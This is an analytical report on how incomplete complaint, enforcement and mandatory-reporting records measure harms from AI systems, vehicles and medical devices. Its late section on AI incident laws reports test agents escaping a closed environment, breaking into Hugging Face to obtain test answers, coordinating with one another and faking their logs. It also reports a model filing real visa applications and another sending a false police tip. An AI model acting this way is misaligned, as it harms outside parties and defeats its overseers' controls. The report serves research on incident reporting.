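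The other assumptions are less fragile. If some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, *e* was below 1 and normal detection was even lower than one third. Normal detection was also lower than one third if the Enron scandal led people to scrutinise other companies more closely than usual, because the ratio then reflects that closer scrutiny. The estimate also assumes that the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients uncovered real misconduct. If it mainly led new auditors to dispute borderline accounting, or lawyers to bring weak lawsuits, the estimate would make normal detection look worse than it was. None of the four measures requires proof of intent to deceive.

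In an average year, about 3.4% of large public companies were engaged in an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. If only 33% of frauds come to light, the full share is about 10%.

One third would be a poor estimate of the share of AI harms that are detected, because few AI systems attract as much scrutiny as a large public company. The MiDAS figures allow a similar calculation if appeals are treated as the normal route to detection and the state's full review as the period of extra scrutiny. People appealed 4,955 fraud findings, and the review reversed about 44,100 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about 10% of the wrongful findings. The true share was lower if some appeals failed or the review missed errors, and could be higher if the review reversed some correct findings.

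Many of the accused could not realistically appeal. When Teddy Broe, another plaintiff, told the agency that he had not received its earlier messages, his penalties and interest already exceeded $8,000.

### Checking databases against case histories

A researcher may not find a case in a database even when it is in the public record. Karpoff's *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* examines four databases that more than 150 papers had used to identify corporate misconduct. Two list corrections to published accounts, one lists shareholder lawsuits, and one lists SEC enforcement releases.

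He and his co-authors compared them with detailed histories of 1,243 cases in which the SEC or the Department of Justice had penalised companies for financial misrepresentation. The histories contain 12,905 events, about ten per case, including press releases, lawsuits, corrections and regulatory orders. This method is useful for checking any incident collection because it starts with cases that certainly belong in the record and counts how many the collection contains.

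| Problem | Range across the four databases |
|---|---|
| Events missing that the database was designed to include | 13% to 61% |
| Average delay after the first public revelation | 109 to 1,008 days |
| Events that regulators' charges linked to fraud | 2.6% to 42.6% |

The delays arise because misconduct usually becomes public in stages, while each database records only one kind of event. A list of FTC orders would have the same weakness: it would date the discovery of Rite Aid's conduct to December 2023, although the conduct was already public in July 2020.

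The low shares of fraud are a labelling problem. A company may correct its accounts because of an honest mistake, so a researcher who counts every correction as fraud fills the reference set with false positives. Removing these cases requires judgement, and researchers differ on which to remove. Results also depend on the database. When Karpoff and his co-authors replaced the cases from one database with those from another, earlier results held up only 39% of the time.

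All 1,243 cases had already led to a penalty, so the omissions are in addition to any misconduct that never led to enforcement. As a rough illustration, if one third of misconduct comes to light and a database omits between 13% and 61% of that third, the database contains between 13% and 29% of all misconduct.

### Selective labels

Enforcement data has a problem that statisticians call selective labels. The true outcome is known only for cases that somebody chose to investigate, and that choice depends on things that may also be related to the outcome.

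*Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014), an earlier draft of the same research, warns that this affects even its carefully assembled case histories. It cites evidence that a company's distance from an SEC office and the career interests of SEC lawyers influence which cases the regulator pursues. If an evaluator trained a fraud detector on these cases and treated all other companies as honest, the detector could learn to flag companies near SEC offices, much as a detector trained on the bank's complaints could learn to flag arguments.

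The labels from the MiDAS review are selective because it covered only people whom the system had accused of fraud. The review can show what share of those accusations were wrong, but it can't be used to calculate the system's sensitivity or specificity. Those calculations require the number of real frauds that MiDAS missed and the number of honest claimants it left alone, and both are unknown because nobody re-examined the claims it had let through.

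Among the accused, however, the review largely removed the problem. Before it, only the few people who had appealed had an independent decision. By examining all the unappealed cases, the agency obtained labels for people who had been too confused, frightened or badly informed to protest. A regulator that can't afford a full review could get a similar benefit by investigating a random sample of cases alongside those that look suspicious. Without such a sample, cases outside the enforcement record are best treated as unknown rather than harmless.

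### When an opponent checks the work

Detection works much better when lawyers or people representing themselves file documents citing court decisions that a chatbot invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

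Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, collects cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best in the United States, where court documents are easier to obtain.

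These errors come to light because the opposing lawyers receive the document, can look up each citation in a legal database, and have a reason to do so, since exposing a fake may help them win. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes how lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner told another large firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, about errors in one of its motions. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its work and reported errors in other filings. By contrast, when a customer asks the bank's agent about her rights, nobody is trying to prove the answer wrong.

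The label is also unusually easy to establish, since it depends only on whether the cited decision exists. The delay is short because the opposing party normally responds within weeks.

Opponents still miss some fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the opposing lawyers learned of the invented citations only after the court raised them. The court declined to award them sanctions. People without lawyers often can't check citations at all, because they have no access to commercial legal databases. The count also leaves out any fake that everyone misses, a limit that National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* points out in similar Canadian figures.

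Subtler errors, such as citing a real decision for something it does not say, are harder to catch. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, used errors from real court filings to define five types of error, then inserted examples into excerpts from briefs written before 2022. They added 300 statements that language models had written about court decisions, and checked those statements by hand. An AI agent running on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its overall scores imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false. If human readers have similar difficulties, court decisions will over-represent invented cases relative to real cases that were misrepresented.

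Showing that a citation is fake also doesn't show that an AI system produced it. Charlotin generally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on invented material, but he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Law360 Canada reports on a study of 111 Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of them and did not settle the source in the other 29. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, likewise warns that his 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases. This hardly matters for testing whether software can spot fake citations, but an evaluator estimating how often chatbots cause them would have to separate confirmed AI use from suspected use.

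The trend is also uncertain. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better AI models for the decline, but reporting delay may explain some of it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 1,390 cases logged for 2026 from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates and cover the whole database, Charlotin has since added about 230 older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

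Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT's default model to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The tests end in late 2025, so newer models may well have reversed that rise. But judges may also have become less inclined to write about fake citations, and nobody has counted the filings that people draft with AI, so the rate of fake citations is unknown even though courts police them closely.

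## Complaints from people affected

Complaints far outnumber lawsuits and often reach an agency years before a court rules on the same conduct. But they are weaker evidence, because usually nobody checks whether the complainant is right. They are also voluntary, whereas the law requires companies to report some medical device failures and vehicle crashes.

### Two American complaint systems

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, takes complaints about financial products such as credit cards and loans. It sends most of them to the company the same day and asks for a response. It doesn't verify the allegations and says it could not do so in practice.

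Under the policy in CFPB's *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (2015), the agency also published complainants' own accounts, known as narratives, with their consent and after removing personal information. The narratives were the most useful part for an evaluator because customers would mention a chatbot there. The agency announced the end of this practice on August 14, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026), arguing that narratives are one-sided and unrepresentative. AFSA's *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026), from a lenders' trade association, agrees that "a complaint is a claim, not a finding". That is true, but evaluators need to read the narrative to check the claim.

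The CFPB still collects complaints and maintains the public database, as the law requires. It has moved the old narratives to an online reading room for records released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Outside researchers can still search those for the word "chatbot", but they would have to request newer narratives and might not get them.

The FTC's Consumer Sentinel is broader. It pools reports that consumers make to the FTC, the CFPB, state and local agencies, and the Better Business Bureaus, which are non-profits that take complaints about companies. According to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025), it received 6.5 million reports in 2024, all unverified. Only law enforcement can search the individual reports. The public sees statistics and whatever the FTC releases on request.

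Sentinel keeps reports for five years. If a shopper had complained about Rite Aid's facial recognition in 2013, the report would have been lost long before the FTC took action in 2023, unless investigators had saved a copy.

### How a victim comes to complain

*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) describes the steps that lead to a report in Sentinel. Victims must realise that something is wrong and find out what they can do. Many then complain to the company, and those who get a satisfactory answer stop there. The rest must decide whether contacting an agency is worth the trouble. With AI harms, victims must also recognise that an AI system was involved, or their complaints will not mention one.

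When a customer believes a wrong answer, the first step fails, as it does for most of the bank's violations. Raval gives similar examples from ordinary fraud, such as people who buy herbal supplements and cannot judge whether they work.

People who are refused something without explanation usually can't tell whether AI was involved. If a rejection letter gives no reason, a loan applicant can't tell whether a model, an employee or her own credit history was responsible. If she complains at all, she will probably complain about the bank. People also blame AI companies that weren't involved. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes complaints about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with Elon Musk's company xAI.

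Some people harmed by AI don't know where to complain. A bank customer has an obvious regulator, but someone who receives dangerous health advice from a free chatbot may not know which agency to contact.

Small losses tend to go unreported because filing a report takes time and rarely brings the money back. The FTC's old online form discouraged people further by telling them early on that the agency could not resolve individual complaints. In October 2020 the FTC cut the form from seven steps to two and emphasised that reports help protect other people. *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) found that completed online complaints rose 28% over the following month, although the number of people coming to the site to complain did not increase.

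### How many victims complain

Measuring how often victims complain requires a sample of victims. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) used surveys the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017, in which people reported their experiences of fraud and whether they had complained to anyone beyond family and friends.

| Who received a complaint | Share of fraud victims |
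|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | about 45% |
| Seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| Bank, card company or other payment service | about 12% |
| Better Business Bureau | just over 2% |
| Any government body | under 3% |
| State or federal agency | under 1% |

In total, 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The share for all fraud may be lower, because surveys miss fraud that victims never noticed. The figures also suggest that a company's own complaints file includes roughly ten times as many victims as a regulator's.

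Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product.

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) measured complaint rates without relying on victims' memories. It compared complaints in Sentinel with company records that identified the victims in nine completed enforcement cases. In the five cases with average losses of roughly $30 to $110, there were between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. In the other four, with average losses of about $500 or more, there were between 28 and 144 per 1,000.

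At those rates, the bank's 200 violations could produce between 0.07 and 29 complaints a year. Estimating violations from complaints is just as uncertain, because ten complaints could come from about 70 violations or nearly 29,000.

Complaint rates also differ between communities. Raval estimates that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the Black share of an area's population rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the Hispanic share. The gap appears both when victims lost tens of dollars and when they lost thousands. He doubts that lack of information explains it, since people who lose thousands have good reason to find out how to complain, and he favours lower social trust as the explanation. Raval compared postal areas, so his estimates don't show how individuals behave. In Anderson's surveys of individuals, Latinos were less likely to complain, but the differences across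 racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall.

Anderson found that more educated victims complained more often and that age made no significant difference. The available comparison by income uses complaints per resident. Raval's 2019 study found higher rates in middle-class areas than in poor ones, no further rise in upper-middle-class areas, and higher rates in older communities. Rates per resident depend on how many people were harmed as well as how often victims complain, so they can hide large differences. Heavily Black areas have only slightly more complaints per resident than areas with few Black residents. After Raval gave extra weight to complaints from areas where victims seldom complain, the estimated rate of victimisation in heavily Black areas was more than three times as high.

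The bank's evaluator could apply similar weights, but Raval derived his from nine fraud cases. Nobody knows whether they hold for chatbot errors.

### What people told the FTC about ChatGPT

In August 2025 the news site Gizmodo obtained a year's worth of complaints about ChatGPT, 93 in total, through a FOIA request. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes disputes over subscriptions, scams on fake ChatGPT sites, and bad advice that allegedly left one person with a sick dog and another with burning skin.

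The most serious complaints concerned mental health. A woman in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication. She could not find a phone number for the company. A Virginia user in their sixties described weeks of conversations about murder investigations and assassination plots, which they said ChatGPT had presented as real.

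Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details. Some still contain enough detail for OpenAI to investigate. One from Washington State gives a date, April 11, 2025, and describes a 57-minute session of 71 exchanges in which ChatGPT assured the user that they were not hallucinating. The complaint is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT may have written part of it. If so, its account of psychological injury is not independent evidence that the injury occurred.

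Another release in September 2025 contained about 200 complaints about AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. FedScoop, the news outlet that obtained it, could not verify the complaints either. Of the nine excerpts in its article, two come from customers who say Anthropic's Claude cut them off from usage they had paid for, and two from people distressed by changes after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. An evaluator could check the complaints about paid usage against account records and advertisements. The complaints about GPT-4o's replacement may describe real suffering even if OpenAI broke no rule. An FTC spokesperson would not say whether the agency was using the complaints to investigate any AI service.

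### False, repeated and prompted complaints

Complaint numbers can change greatly for reasons other than a change in the underlying problem. The CFPB received just over 150,000 complaints about credit reports in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. It attributes the increase to credit repair firms that use its system as a business tool, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that can act for individuals, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores.

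The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, nevertheless says many of the complaints were justified. The three big credit bureaus reported closing 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. These figures aren't a reliable count of valid complaints, because companies had interpreted the category differently.

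The CFPB has since made filing complaints harder. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency added three pages of notices that people must click through before filing. It has also introduced two-factor authentication. If complaints fall, the reason may be these hurdles rather than fewer errors in credit reports.

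AI can also increase complaints about matters other than AI. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, reports that complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were over 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, and attributes the rise to AI drafting tools, legal reform and greater awareness of rights. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports a similar surge at Ireland's data protection regulator. This complicates the use of complaints to track AI harms, because wider use of chatbots both creates more opportunities for harm and makes complaining easier.

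Publicity prompts both genuine and mistaken complaints. If a newspaper reported that the bank's agent misstates the law, some customers would realise that it had misled them months earlier and complain, while others would complain about correct answers. Recording each complaint under the date of the conversation corrects for the delay in the genuine ones, but only checking each case can remove the mistaken ones.

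### Turning complaints into labels

The evaluator first has to find the relevant complaints, which may not mention "AI". The search should therefore include the agent's name, words such as "chat", "assistant", "robot" and "automated", and phrases such as "said I couldn't dispute". The evaluator can then read a random sample of the complaints that the search did not return to find wording it missed.

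The next step is to merge duplicates. One customer may write to the bank, the CFPB and a BBB about the same conversation, which should count as one case with three complaints attached. Raval dropped anyone who had filed six or more complaints in a year. That is reasonable for comparing communities, but in a reference set it could discard real violations, since a persistent complainant may be right. Filtering by internet address is also risky because many people without broadband file from a library, as a consumer advocate points out in National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

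The evaluator then matches each case to the bank's records, using the customer's account, the date and the subject of the conversation. Some cases will not match, perhaps because the customer gave the wrong date or the bank has deleted the chat. The evaluator leaves these unresolved, because labelling them harmless would reward the bank for deleting records.

For the matched cases, two lawyers independently read the transcript and check whether the customer had the right in question on that date. A third settles any disagreement. The lawyers should decide separately whether the agent broke the rule and whether the customer lost anything as a result, because the two questions can require different evidence. In one complaint in the Gizmodo release, a Pennsylvania user said that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to be contacting human support, and that the wait sent their blood pressure to dangerous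 levels. A transcript could settle the first allegation, but the second needs medical evidence. The user also said that ChatGPT had later confessed to putting its brand before customers' well-being. The transcript could prove that ChatGPT wrote those words, but a chatbot's account of its own motives is poor evidence of what they were.

Mistaken complaints are worth keeping because they provide harmless cases that look like violations. For example, a customer might complain after being told, correctly, that the deadline for a dispute had passed. A detector needs to classify such cases correctly, and random sampling seldom finds them.

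### When ten complaints become twenty

Suppose that 5% of the bank's 200 affected customers complain, close to Anderson's 4.8% for government bodies and BBBs. That gives 10 complaints a year. The next year there are 20. Any of the following could be the cause:

| What changed | Conversations | Violations | Victims who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 10 million | 200 | 5% | 10 |
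| The agent makes twice as many errors | 10 million | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Customers use the agent twice as much | 20 million | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| A newspaper covers the problem | 10 million | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Each complainant files twice | 10 million | 200 | 5% | 20 |
| The agent improves, but far more victims complain | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Harm rises in only two of these five explanations, and the agent becomes more dangerous per conversation in only one. In the last, complaints double even though harm falls by half.

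Chance could also be responsible. If nothing had changed and the complaints were independent of one another, 30 complaints over two years would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly between the years about one time in ten.

The evaluator can rule out some of these explanations by removing duplicates and checking the bank's traffic figures. To test for a general rise in complaining, the evaluator can look at complaints about something the agent doesn't affect, such as service in branches. Grosz and Raval similarly confirmed that complaints to the FTC by phone had not jumped along with those made online. But this comparison would miss the effect of a newspaper story about the agent, which would increase complaints about the agent but not about branches. To separate that effect from a real increase in errors, the evaluator needs a count that doesn't depend on customers coming forward, such as one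 from a review of the bank's logs.

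## Reports that companies must file by law

A bank customer can decide that a complaint isn't worth the trouble, but a company with a legal duty to report risks a penalty if it stays silent. Bias in company reports therefore comes less from unwillingness to report than from gaps in what the reports cover. The law applies only to events that meet its definition, and a company can report only the events it finds out about.

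Suppose two carmakers each have 100 crashes that meet the legal definition. The first learns of 90 because its cars send an alert after every hard impact. The second relies on customers, lawyers and newspapers, and learns of 20. If both report every crash they know about, both obey the law, but the first appears 4.5 times as dangerous.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which currently names 106 companies. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but require a human to watch the road throughout.

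NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash on a public road if its automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the outcome was serious enough. The 30-second window covers cases in which a driver took over shortly before the crash, so the record may include crashes that the system did not cause. The reporting deadlines depend on when the company learns of the crash.

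| Most serious outcome | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the next month | No report |
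| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

Companies must report allegations they have not verified, including those they learn of from the news or a lawsuit. NHTSA rejected proposals for extra verification because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Evaluators should therefore label these allegations "reported" until a police report or an investigation confirms the details.

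Amendments that took effect on June 16, 2025 introduced the exemption for minor collisions in which another vehicle hits the automated one. NHTSA wanted fewer reports of minor crashes because they seldom gave it anything to act on. The amendments also removed a one-day deadline for reporting some crashes and the requirement to file a report for months with no crashes. A missing report can now mean that a company had no crashes, did not notice them or failed to report them.

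The new rules also complicate comparisons over time. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that self-driving crashes fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to about 5.5 in 2025, but the rules changed during that period. Unless their selection of crashes already excluded the newly exempt ones, part of the fall comes from the rules, though probably not all of it. At the 2024 rate, 2025 would have had about 1,760 crashes. To explain the whole fall, the exemption would have had to remove about 740 of them in little more than half a year.

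### Crashes the carmaker doesn't know about

Robotaxi operators usually learn of crashes quickly because their vehicles have many sensors and good data links. But private owners drive most Level 2 vehicles, and NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts the company. It also warns that companies with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone.

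In early 2024, Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour in two fatal crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when federal investigators contacted it, according to Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products.

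Ford was already collecting data from the San Antonio car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that one of Ford's programs recorded alerts to the driver and captured its last sample six seconds before the crash. But Ford had designed these programs to evaluate its driver-assistance system, and they did not transmit data on airbag deployments. The NTSB concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that NHTSA's Level 2 data probably do not reflect the full extent of such crashes.

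Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify crashes whenever they have the technical means to do so. NHTSA kept its existing rule, noting that it already covers information from any source, but the rule doesn't help when a company has received no information about a crash.

### Missing miles and uncounted human crashes

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so an evaluator who wants a crash rate has to find or estimate the miles separately. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, argues that without such figures the data have limited use for meaningful analysis. NHTSA declined requests to add mileage. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

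Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is even harder, because people often don't report their crashes. NHTSA's study of the economic cost of crashes in 2019 estimated that police never hear of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. If police record two crashes of each kind per million miles, the true rates are about 5 for property damage (2 ÷ 0.4) and 2.9 for injuries (2 ÷ 0.68). A robotaxi company that reported every crash and drove exactly as safely as people would therefore appear to have 2.5 times as many property-damage crashes per mile. Comparisons of deaths or airbag deployments are more reliable because fewer of these go unrecorded.

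The public files also leave out details that an evaluator may need. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and any part of the written account of the crash that they consider confidential. NHTSA also removes the exact day and part of the vehicle's identification number, which makes it harder to match a crash to a police report.

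### Cruise's incomplete account

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

Cruise did report the collision, so a simple count of crashes would have been correct. But the written account would have seriously misled an evaluator who used it to judge the software. It described a collision that another driver had set in motion, whereas the dragging happened because the robotaxi's software moved the car. Cruise later recalled its fleet to change how the vehicles behave after a crash.

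Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty in a settlement that NHTSA announced in September 2024. Two months later it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Under the current order, civil penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. Such penalties encourage truthful reporting only if someone is likely to discover an omission. The safest approach for an evaluator is to keep every version of a report with its date and check the account against video or police records where these exist.

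### Medical devices that use AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause one if it happened again. MAUDE therefore contains some near misses, whereas NHTSA has refused to require near-miss reports because of the extra work for companies.

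*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked roughly 820 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so most devices had none. That could mean they were safe, that few hospitals used them, or that nobody recognised their errors. The researchers also found reports with blank fields and events in the wrong category.

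A report about an AI device may have nothing to do with its AI. Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* and judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108. Another 148 contained too little information to tell. An evaluator who counted all 429 as AI failures would have at least 173 false positives.

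Changes in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and injuries involving a navigation system for sinus surgery since its maker added AI in 2021. The FDA had received eight in the device's roughly three years on the market before that. The rise justifies an investigation, but surgeons may also have used the device more, and the reports don't establish that AI caused the problems.

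MAUDE works best for devices that visibly break. If a program that reads scans misses a tumour, it may appear to be working normally, and the doctor who relied on it may never learn of the error.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Research on medicines provides a benchmark for under-reporting. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which used a more thorough method, such as reviewing patients' records, to find out how many adverse reactions the normal reporting system missed. The median share missed was 94%.

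If only 6% of reactions reach the system, ten reports represent about 170 reactions. But the middle half of the estimates put the unreported share between 82% and 98%, so the same ten reports could easily represent 56 reactions or 500. Studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug found slightly less underreporting, with a median of 85%.

Most of these losses occur before any company's legal duty begins. A drug maker must pass on the reactions it learns about, but it depends on doctors and patients to recognise and report them. The 94% doesn't transfer directly to AI systems, because doctors at least know that drugs have side effects and that a reporting system exists, while the invented bank's customers have no reason to suspect its agent.

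### Laws written for AI

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers moved that year to postpone the underlying high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028.

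California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations can cost large developers up to $1 million each, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the normal deadline to 72 hours. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that they define an incident in essentially the same way as California's law.

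That definition is narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of its four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

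The three state laws would cover none of the bank's 200 violations, because losing the right to dispute a card payment causes no physical injury and the bank didn't develop the model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want the reporting duty to extend along the chain of companies that deploy a model. A developer that publishes a model for others to download and run often can't see what goes wrong, much as Ford couldn't see its cars' airbags inflate.

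### The breach of Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack.

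KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on July 21.

In July, Arnold and Llerena considered whether California law required a report. Nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the category for deception could apply. They thought one could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI. They also thought the exception for tests might not apply, since OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment and had not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

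At a hearing on August 10, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This is further evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it doesn't establish whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The official was judging only whether the company owed the state a report, so an evaluator can't treat the statement as a finding that the agents behaved safely.

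OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach but did not report it to California authorities. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation, even though the breach arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that the definition includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

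OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Voluntary guidance that three US federal agencies published in October already includes a broader definition. Its term "control incident", described in Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is harmed. The Hugging Face breach fits this description much more easily, as does an episode in which an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website.

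A broader definition would not help companies discover incidents sooner. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. Even if the tip had been reportable under California's 15-day rule, the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic detected it, about two months after the event.

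### Who can read the reports

The older systems publish individual cases. Most of the newer ones don't.

| Reporting duty | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | Individual reports, updated monthly, with some details withheld |
| FDA device reports | Individual reports in MAUDE, without patients' identities |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | No public register of reports |
| California's SB 53 | Anonymised summaries, due annually from 2027 |
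| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Nothing yet, since neither law has taken effect |

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, as LexBlog notes. The state may also let companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even one that doesn't require reports to California, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the state does this, some incidents may never appear in the state's summaries.

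There are good arguments for keeping reports confidential. A report may contain trade secrets or describe a software flaw that others could exploit before anyone fixes it. Hoefer adds that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. If companies expect reports to become evidence against them, they have a reason to write less or investigate less thoroughly.

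But secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a law is working, because outsiders can't distinguish a year without incidents from one in which companies didn't report them. At the August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Secrecy also keeps other developers from learning from the failures. Arnold and Llerena argue that the investigation of the Hugging Face breach will go better because outside experts discussed it publicly and asked questions that OpenAI's summary hadn't answered.

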